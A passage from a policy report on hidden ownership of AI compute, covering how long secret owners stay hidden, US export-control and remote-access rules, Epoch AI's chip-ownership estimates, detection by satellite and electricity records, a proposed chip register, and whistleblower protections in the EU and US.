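These figures are easier to compare under a simple model in which a hidden owner has the same chance of exposure every month, however long the secret has already lasted. If half of all cases are exposed within *m* years, the share still hidden after *t* years is 2 to the power −*t*/*m*. With a median of 3 years, about 21% of the remaining cases are exposed each year, so 79% are still hidden after one year, 63% after two and 31% after five.

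The model fits the fraud data well. With ACFE's median duration of one year, it predicts that 25% of frauds last more than two years and 3% more than five. The actual figures were 22% and 5%.

The constant-chance model fits Beri and Baker's cases badly. Under this model, the mean is the median divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), so a median of 3 years implies a mean of 4.3 years, but the actual mean is 7. Only about one case in 400 should last 26 years or more, but two of the 19 did. Without those two cases, the mean falls to about 4 years, close to the prediction.

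Two cases are thin evidence for a longer tail, but there is good reason to expect one because some secrets are easier to discover than others. Suppose half of all cases are easy to discover and stay hidden for an average of 2 years, while the other half are hard and average 12. The median of the whole group is still 3 years, but the mean is now 7, as in the data. The upper quartile is about 8.6 years, close to the 8 that Beri and Baker found. Other mixtures would fit the data too.

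| Years since the control began | Still hidden if all cases have the same chance | Still hidden if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 76% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 5 | 31% | 37% |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |

The two versions differ little in the first two years, but after ten years the mixture leaves more than twice as many owners hidden. Nearly nine out of ten cases still hidden after five years are hard ones, so an owner who has stayed hidden that long is less likely to be found in the next year than one who started hiding last month.

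### Why exposed cases understate the delay

All of these samples contain only cases that somebody discovered, which can make the delay look much too short in a young industry. Suppose that people began hiding their control of AI compute four years ago, that new cases have begun at a steady rate since then, and that the true delay has a median of 3 years and a mean of 4.3. The public would know about only 35% of the cases by now, and their average delay would be 1.1 years, about a quarter of the true mean. The error shrinks as the industry gets older, but the samples will never include owners whom nobody exposes.

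On the related question of how long cartels last, Harrington and Wei show that estimates based on discovered cartels can be too high or too low. Discovered cartels are a fair sample if every cartel has the same chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery. If some are easier to discover, the sample contains too many of them, and because discovery ends them early, the average duration is too low. If some are less stable, many of those collapse before anyone notices, so the sample contains too many long-lived cartels and the average is too high. According to García-Verdugo and colleagues' summary of the results, the average could be up to 10% too high or 15% too low.

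A sample of exposed owners would miss many people who held a stake for a few months and then sold it, which could make hidden stakes look longer-lived than they are. But a stake that nobody ever discovers has an unlimited disclosure delay, however briefly the owner held it. Exposed cases therefore almost certainly understate the disclosure delay, even if they give a reasonable idea of how long people keep their stakes.

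Estimates of how many cases never come to light are little better than guesses. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that most published opinions put the share of cartels that authorities uncover between 10% and 33%. Harrington and Wei argue that data on discovered cartels can't support such a figure. The data show how quickly cartels end, but a rate of 17% a year could mean either that authorities catch nearly all of them or that nearly all collapse unnoticed.

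For bribery there is at least a sign that many cases are missing. OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that 16 of the 46 parties to its anti-bribery convention had reported no penalties for foreign bribery by the end of 2024. At least one company from those countries had probably paid a bribe.

### The number of people who know

A secret should be harder to keep if more people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The expected rate of leaks is then

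*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and the probability that the secret is out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals: the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each secret came out. PRISM, which involved up to 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest estimate, about 4 leaks per million people a year. The FBI case, which involved 500 people over six years, gave the highest, 245 per million.

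Hidden ownership usually involves far fewer people. If 20 people, such as lawyers, bankers and nominees, know who really owns a data-centre company, the chance of a leak would take about 140 years to reach one half, even at the highest of these rates. With 1,000 people, it would take about 3 years at the highest rate and 170 years at the lowest.

An estimate of 140 years is hard to reconcile with the known cases, nearly all of which became public within a decade. The main reason is probably that Grimes deliberately left out discovery by outsiders. Much of what the public knows about Megaspeed came from customs records, loan registers and a short-seller's research, none of which depended on an insider talking. An owner with only a few confidants has little to fear from insider leaks but may still have left filings that outsiders can find.

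Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that three exposed conspiracies can't show how often conspiracies fail, because nobody knows how many others remain secret. Grimes also counted whole institutions as conspirators. The 30,000 people counted for PRISM were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers because they lower the estimate of *p*, which makes secrets seem easier to keep. That caution is sensible when arguing that huge conspiracies fail, but it makes small ones look too safe. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, *p* would be 100 times higher. A group of 20 would still have a 50% chance of keeping its secret for about 85 years, so the number of people involved doesn't by itself explain why hidden owners are discovered sooner.

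Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this goes slightly too far, since all three worked in or for the institutions concerned and so were more likely than outsiders to find out. An employee at a company-formation firm has the same advantage, because they can open the file even though they may have no part in hiding the owner.

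The model also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that people often ignore or disbelieve leaks and even confessions. This matters less for hidden ownership than for a conspiracy theory that rests on somebody's word, because investigators can check a leaked share agreement against other records.

The model had a mathematical error too. The magazine Little Atoms reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong, and also questioned why the chance of a leak should stay constant when some secrets matter less as they age. In *Correction* (March 2016), Grimes replaced the formula for groups whose size changes over time but kept his conclusions, which assumed groups of constant size. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), the journal's handling editor had expected the conclusions to survive, while a critic replied that a method is suspect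 if a major error makes no difference to its results. The editor seems to be right that the conclusions survive, because the original formula was correct for groups of constant size.

A more practical reason for doubt is that, in ACFE's data, frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all lasted a median of 12 months. Larger groups stole much more, so they may have been better at hiding it, which would cancel out the extra risk of a leak. The records a person can access may also matter more than how many people know the secret. The source of the Panama Papers exposed the owners of thousands of companies at once, though most of those owners had probably told very few people.

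### Chip generations and new models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a week after 7Road International became Megaspeed. By the time the press exposed Megaspeed 31 months later, GPT-5 had been out for two months. Leading AI developers now tend to release new frontier models every few months, so the same delay today would span several releases.

Chips change more slowly. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and its successor, Blackwell, two years later, and has since aimed for a new generation about once a year. Older chips remain useful for some years after a new generation appears, so a hidden owner exposed after three years could still be using the same chips.

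The table below applies the constant-chance model to these intervals. It uses the medians from ACFE's fraud cases and Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases.

| Interval | Still hidden with a 1-year median | Still hidden with a 3-year median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, enough for many training runs | 71% | 89% |
| 1 year, Nvidia's recent target for a new generation | 50% | 79% |
| 2 years, from the H100 to Blackwell | 25% | 63% |

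Whether a late exposure is still useful depends on what the owner wanted. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. Somebody who secretly controls a data centre to train one model may need only six months of secrecy, and seizing the chips later won't remove the copies of the model. An owner who wants rental income or lasting influence over an AI developer has to stay hidden for much longer, and has more to lose if exposed in the third year.

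For enforcement, when an authority first suspects something may matter more than when the public learns of it, provided the authority acts. Nvidia did not cut off Megaspeed until nine months after the US official's visit.

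## Finding undeclared owners of compute: ownership rules and chip counts

Megaspeed, Aivres and RiCloud AI came to public attention because somebody looked into those particular companies. Governments can also search more systematically, by making sellers find out who owns every buyer or by comparing the number of chips sold with the number whose owners are known. Either approach could reveal undeclared compute, meaning compute whose owner or controller the authorities should know but don't.

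### The Affiliates Rule

For most of its history, the Entity List did not apply to a listed company's subsidiary unless the subsidiary was also listed. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, adopted the Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones.

The rule was in force for six weeks. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year, and the Bureau has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to the National Law Review, the US agreed to the first suspension in return for a pause in China's export controls on rare earth minerals, and the new date matches the end of a longer trade truce. A further delay is quite possible, since the rule has become a bargaining tool.

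The 50% test adds together the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company holds 30% of a chip buyer and another holds 20%, the rule covers the buyer. Any company the rule covers also counts as a restricted owner, so the rule can reach companies further down an ownership chain. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. The rule covers all three, although the listed company's economic interest in C is only 12.5%. If the listed company instead owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B, the rule covers neither A nor B, although the listed company's economic interest in B is 49%.

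A listed company could hold 49% of a buyer and appoint its whole board, and the buyer would still be outside the rule, because the rule counts only ownership. The same arrangement would clearly be control under the CFIUS definition. Exporters can check a percentage more easily than a private contract, which is a reasonable argument for a simple threshold, but anyone who wants to avoid the rule knows exactly what percentage to stay below.

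Under the rule, an exporter who knows that a listed company owns part of a foreign buyer, but can't tell whether listed owners' combined share reaches 50%, must find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. This requirement doesn't help if the exporter doesn't know about the listed owner. A buyer that discloses a listed shareholder may therefore face more questions than one whose listed shareholder hides behind a nominee.

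Exporters have good reason to take such rules seriously. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of about $252 million for shipping machines through South Korea to a listed company in China without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, which is the legal maximum.

The chip industry's objection is about competition. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to avoid controls that the US imposes alone and that put it at a disadvantage, presumably because a foreign rival can sell to the same buyer while asking fewer questions. This concern is serious for ordinary chips but weaker for the most powerful AI chips, which have few substitutes and which a separate US rule covers worldwide.

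### Licences that depend on headquarters

A broader test already applies to advanced AI chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send them to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies wherever the buyer is located. The parent doesn't have to be on any list, but someone still has to identify it.

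On 19 November 2026 BIS added a requirement that largely avoids this problem. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal and will decide applications case by case.

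A buyer could pass the 2023 test if its Chinese parent stayed hidden. Under the new test, a buyer in Malaysia needs a licence unless it can show that it has an American headquarters, so it gains much less by hiding its parent. The drawback is that honest buyers have to apply too. Hidden owners also have a new reason to look American, for example by buying a small company in California and moving the headquarters there.

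Exporters who use the American exemption must send BIS a monthly report listing the ultimate parent of the recipient and of the end user, the product, quantity and date. BIS staff could use these reports to spot a suspicious new "American" buyer, if the exporter has identified the right parent and the staff have time to read them.

Applied to the three companies, the rules give the following results:

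| Rule | Megaspeed | Aivres | RiCloud AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule, if it were in force | Not covered before its own listing, since it had no known listed owner | Not covered, because it is a US company | Not covered, because it is a US company |
| 2023 headquarters test | No licence needed on the public record, which leads to a Singaporean owner | No licence needed to sell it chips in California | No licence needed for chips it buys and keeps in the US |
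| November 2026 licences | Needed for shipments to its companies in Southeast Asia | Needed for its shipments to Megaspeed in Malaysia | Possibly exempt because of its San Jose headquarters, but the 2023 test would then require a licence |

None of these rules would have stopped Nvidia from selling to Aivres or RiCloud AI in California, because a sale inside the United States isn't an export. This is true even for Aivres, whose Chinese parent has been on the Entity List since 2023. If the same parent owned a server maker in Malaysia, the Affiliates Rule would cover it.

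The Affiliates Rule would have been useful against Megaspeed only after somebody had exposed it. Now that Megaspeed is on the Entity List, the rule would extend the restrictions to its Australian subsidiary, which BIS left off the list, if Megaspeed owns at least half of it. The rule would not extend them to the American subsidiary. It also would not extend Apex's restrictions to its parent, Alibaba, because it applies only to companies that a listed company owns.

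The licences for the five countries would have made the biggest difference. If they had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed permission to ship to Malaysia and Indonesia, regardless of what anyone believed about Alice Huang's role. BIS might have given that permission, since it had no published evidence against the company at the time, but it would have had a file on the buyer two years before newspapers reported on it.

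### Identifying a compute provider's customers

Rules about who buys chips don't identify the people who rent them. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers, like banks, should verify the identity of large customers and their beneficial owners, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. These duties would apply only above a threshold of computing power, so a student renting a few chips would be exempt.

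US law moved part of the way towards this in November 2026. Under the same BIS rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that gives access to a large amount of compute to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres count together if their networks let them work as one.

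To find out who the customers are, the exporter has to ask the data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note in the rule that requires information on whether any customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China or the other countries. Unlike the Affiliates Rule, therefore, this check covers control. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the exporter knows about the prohibited use. (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve.)

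The rule is much narrower than Egan and Heim's proposal. It targets customers with links to particular countries, so a customer with secret owners in Switzerland, for example, could pass. It also depends on exports and transfers abroad, which seems to leave out an American provider renting out chips in Texas. The exporter collects the answers, so the government may not see them unless somebody applies for a licence or comes under investigation.

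These checks would work well on a customer like Apex, whose filings name Alibaba, but less well on one with a nominee, because a data centre can compare the customer's answers only with company registers and any papers the customer provides.

BIS also claims that the 2023 test already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, even if another company received them. According to Holland & Knight, this would include cases where the Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's compute. On that reading, Megaspeed's suppliers may have needed licences all along if Apex's deposits in effect paid for the machines. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments contestable.

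There is also some doubt about whether BIS has the power to regulate rented compute. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law. That history would help anyone who challenged the rule in court. Meanwhile, data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

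### How Epoch AI counts chips

A count can show how much compute is unaccounted for without starting from any particular suspect. Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips the makers have sold, mainly from their revenue and average prices. It then uses different evidence for each group of owners:

- **Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle:** Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers supply about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending help to divide this half between them. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of the revenue at 21%. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves.
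- **CoreWeave:** The company disclosed that it had 250,000 graphics processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Later figures for its power capacity make it possible to estimate what it has added.
- **xAI:** The estimate comes from the capacity of its two data centres near Memphis.
- **Chinese customers:** These get the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed for the Chinese market, and all of Huawei's.

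Whatever remains goes into a category called "Other". Nobody follows individual chips from the factory to an owner.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to the number of chips sold because big customers get discounts. If they make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, they get (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 1.056 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. Epoch AI corrects for this and can also check some of its results against other figures. For example, its estimate of CoreWeave's chips implies 2025 revenue of about $4.9 billion, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported.

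In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used Epoch AI's data to examine how much compute could be hidden. They reported that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips could be traced to the company that owned them. The rest were 1.12 million chips attributed to China and 3.36 million with other owners.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. Epoch AI's estimates for other companies are also consistent with this reading. The five big American companies hold 71%, or about 14.3 million, and adding CoreWeave and xAI brings this to 15.7 million.

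| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |

The difference in units matters because one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents could be only 400,000 physical chips, which are easier to move and store than a million would be. The totals are also a year old, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

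Epoch AI's more recent *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI assumes that none of it came from the big American customers, so it must be part of the 3.36 million in the last row. At the median, smuggled chips make up about a fifth of that row, leaving about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

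### Chips without a named owner

Most of that remainder is probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the unassigned Nvidia chips. Another large group is projects that national governments promote but companies usually own. These projects supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Epoch AI put Tesla in the "Other" category to keep its charts simple, even though Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents.

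Conversely, a chip with a named owner can still have a hidden co-owner, because Epoch AI credits jointly owned compute, including some of xAI's, to the technology company. Neither a secret investor in a well-known company nor a secret customer of Microsoft would leave a gap in the count.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the unassigned compute, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This is a sensible guess, but a million would still be enough for ten clusters of 100,000, each about as large as OpenAI's whole supply at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000. The same million could instead make up some 1,300 clusters just below the BIS threshold for rented compute.

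A gap of a million could also be an error in the estimates. Epoch AI's range for Google's own chips alone, 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, is wider than that. The same uncertainty could just as easily hide a real gap. The count is therefore good evidence that nobody has secretly built a rival to Google, but it can't rule out a hidden cluster big enough to train a powerful model.

Trade statistics don't name buyers, but they offer a separate check on chips that cross borders, since two countries should record the same shipment. In an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because the US restricts the trade and China doesn't, so a smuggler has more reason to mislead Malaysian officials than Chinese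 ones. But the two countries might also classify some machines differently, or China might record Malaysia as the origin of servers that came from elsewhere.

### Satellites and electricity records

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building itself may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. Smaller sites lack this feature:

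| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A data centre |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10. Intelligence agencies may also do better with unpublished images and methods.

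The limit also allows more hidden compute with each generation of chips. By Epoch AI's estimates of power use, 10 megawatts can run about 6,800 H100s. The same power can run about 4,800 of Nvidia's B200s, but those provide as much compute as around 12,000 H100s.

Electricity records can help find undeclared compute because AI chips that run day and night draw steady power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and an investigator would have to pick them out from millions of ordinary customers of similar size.

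Anyone can buy satellite images, but electricity records require the power company's cooperation. The advantage of electricity records for tracing owners is that the bill has a customer's name on it, even if that customer is only a company like "Abilene DC 1, LLC".

A satellite image shows a building but not who owns the chips inside. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had assigned 78% of the world's AI compute to a named company but had located the sites containing only about 15%. For example, it knows roughly how much compute Microsoft has, but not where most of it is. An undeclared owner can also put their servers in a large, publicly known commercial data centre, where neither the cooling towers nor the electricity bill would reveal the owner.

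### A register of chips

A chip register would link each chip to an owner and a location. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would require compute providers to identify their customers.

The proposals would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the data centre. This is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to register, since their owners would have to declare them.

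The existing rules produce parts of such a register. BIS will receive the monthly reports on chips going to American companies in the five countries, and licence applications for chips going to everyone else there. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Neither set of records would necessarily show where a chip goes after a second or third sale.

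Suppose a Singapore company registers 5,000 H100s at a data centre in Malaysia. The manufacturers' sales records can show whether it received 5,000 or 8,000. An electricity bill can show whether the site uses the roughly 7 megawatts that 5,000 would need, and an inspector can compare the serial numbers on the machines with those in the register. All of these checks could match the register even if the registered owner is a nominee for someone else. A leaked nominee agreement could then reveal the real owner.

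The register would in turn make leaks easier to check. If a reseller's invoices leaked, investigators could look up the serial numbers to find out whether the machines exist and who claims to own them now. If nobody had registered one of the machines, investigators would have a specific machine to look for, which is far more useful than a gap of a million chips in a worldwide estimate.

One objection is the cost. Recording a serial number and a buyer is cheap compared with a chip that costs $30,000 or more, and far fewer companies own AI chips than would have had to report under the Corporate Transparency Act. Inspections are much more expensive, and their cost depends on how many chips an owner can have before they apply. One of the eight proposals would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. At $30,000–40,000 each, 16 cost around half a million dollars, so the duty would fall on many universities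 and small companies. A threshold of 1,000 would be far cheaper to enforce, but owners could stay below it by splitting their chips between several companies. To prevent this, the register would have to add together all the chips with the same beneficial owner, which requires ownership information that is often missing.

Companies would also object that the register exposes trade secrets. They rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy, and a public list of sites and quantities would show competitors how much compute an AI developer has and help thieves or saboteurs choose a target. A confidential register would avoid this, but journalists and researchers couldn't check its entries, just as they can't check those in Singapore's register of controllers. Publishing each company's total and keeping the addresses confidential seems a fair compromise. Epoch AI already publishes estimates for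 the largest companies, so an official total would reveal little new about them. Smaller owners would lose more privacy, but the public also knows the least about them.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments may shield their own projects. A state could leave its military data centres off the register, or allow a favoured company to report late or not at all. It could also buy chips made at home. US export records would not include Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI assigns all of them to Chinese customers as a group because it has no breakdown by company. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the US and China would check each other's enforcement, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise before the technical limits do.

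The suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests that they are right to worry about politics. The US had adopted the rule to close a loophole in its own controls, but suspended it because a trade deal mattered more at the time. An international register would need many governments to keep supplying accurate information through disputes like this. If one stopped, others could still watch its territory by satellite, but they would see only the larger buildings and have to guess whose chips were inside.

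## Legal protection for people who leak ownership records

Suppose an employee of a server reseller, data centre, law firm or AI developer has an email proving that a company's declared owner is false. Whether the law protects them if they reveal this depends above all on whether the false declaration broke a law. It also depends on the country, the kind of organisation they work for, and whether they tell their employer, an authority or a journalist.

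Proposals for policing AI rely heavily on leakers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert AI projects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says employees, contractors and local residents might know of an undeclared data centre. The law treats these three groups very differently.

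### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, or the Whistleblower Directive, gives the broadest protection. It covers people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive applies to it. The Directive sets no conditions on their motives.

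The Directive applies only to certain areas of EU law. These include the anti-money-laundering rules, which contain the duty to declare beneficial owners, although the Directive does not name beneficial ownership itself. It should therefore cover an employee in Germany who reports a false entry in the register. It also treats an arrangement that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose as a breach, which could help someone who reports an owner for splitting a stake to stay below 25%. An employee whose report concerns only US export controls has a much weaker case, because those are not EU law.

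The employee can report to the employer or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel for reports, and firms subject to the money-laundering rules need one whatever their size. A company-formation agent with five staff therefore needs a channel, but a server reseller with 40 probably doesn't. If the employer dismisses or demotes the employee after the report, it must prove that it had a good reason unrelated to the report.

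The conditions for going to a journalist are stricter. The employee must normally have reported to an authority first and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence. A company can move servers out of a building overnight, so this last exception might fit hidden compute well. But an employee who relies on it could lose their job if a court decides it doesn't apply.

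All 27 member states had passed national laws under the Directive by April 2026, but none fully complied with it, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026). Some countries protect only people who first report to the organisation where the wrongdoing happened, according to the network's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*. This rule works badly in the test case because, if the reseller is part of the deception, the employee has to warn the people who can delete the email.

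### The extension to the AI Act

The Directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). On the same day, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to investigate and fine their developers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

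The AI Office already had an online tool for whistleblowers. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that users should learn within 14 working days whether the office can handle their case. Before August, the office could offer them confidentiality but no automatic protection against retaliation.

The extension protects fewer reports about hidden owners than it seems to, because the AI Act regulates models and their uses, not shareholdings. Having a secret investor does not in itself put an AI developer in breach of the Act, though it might if the investor could copy the model. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, written for AI workers, gives inadequate cybersecurity at a developer as an example of a breach that an employee could safely report.

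### Laws for AI workers in the United States

US law protects private-sector whistleblowers subject by subject. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest AI models if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

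Accountants and lawyers are the most likely to know who really owns an AI developer, but SB 53 mostly leaves them out. It also leaves out contractors and resellers' staff. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal to a manager or a public body, but not when they report it to a newspaper.

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill from six senators of both parties, would go much further. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of almost any business who report a violation of federal law related to the development or use of AI, which would probably include chip smuggling. It also covers reports of security lapses that could let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", which might apply to a developer that gives a secret foreign investor access to its models.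 A worker who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and sue if the department has not decided within 180 days. A worker who wins would get the job back and double back pay.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to a committee the same day. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) recorded no further progress by June 2026. Supporters include 22 whistleblower and AI groups, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

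Even if the bill became law, it would not help an employee whose company has a secret owner but has broken no federal law. The Treasury's exemption for domestic companies has made this situation common, because it removed a violation that employees could have reported.

### Rewards for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects using their information, if these exceed $1 million. It has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. In the test case, a whistleblower could earn a reward if a listed company had misled its investors about an owner or a major customer. The Treasury has a similar scheme for money laundering, which Congress extended to sanctions offences in 2022.

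Neither scheme was designed for export controls, the rules a false owner in the chip trade is most likely to evade. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to fill this gap by rewarding tips to BIS, the export-control bureau.

A reward of 10–30% of the $252 million penalty that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February would have been between $25 million and $76 million. But a tip that only puts a company on the Entity List would earn nothing, because a listing brings in no money. A shell company that has already resold its chips may also have no money left to pay a fine. Rewards therefore work best against large, solvent companies, whose owners are probably not the best hidden.

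US schemes can reward foreigners too, but their protection against dismissal often doesn't apply abroad. In 2014 a federal appeals court refused to apply the SEC scheme's protection to a Siemens compliance officer in China. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which excludes those who have reported only to their employer.

| Law | Report to the employer | Report to an authority | Disclosure to a journalist |
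|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protected, if the false owner breaches a law in its scope | Protected, on the same condition | Protected if an authority fails to act, or in some urgent cases |
| SB 53 | Protected only for safety staff at developers of the largest models | Same as for the employer | Not protected |
| SEC reward scheme | Not protected by the scheme | Protected, with a possible reward, for securities offences | Not protected |
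| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Would protect reports of federal offences and serious dangers | Same as for the employer | Would not protect |
| Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights | Possibly protected | Possibly protected | Possibly protected, after a court weighs six criteria |

### The criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in 46 countries, including Switzerland and the UK. The leading judgment on leaks from private companies is the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In late 2012 he gave a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters, which later became part of ICIJ's LuxLeaks investigation. PwC dismissed him, and the Luxembourg courts fined him €1,000.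 The Court held, by 12 votes to 5, that his conviction violated his freedom of expression.

The Court weighs six criteria together, with no fixed order of importance:

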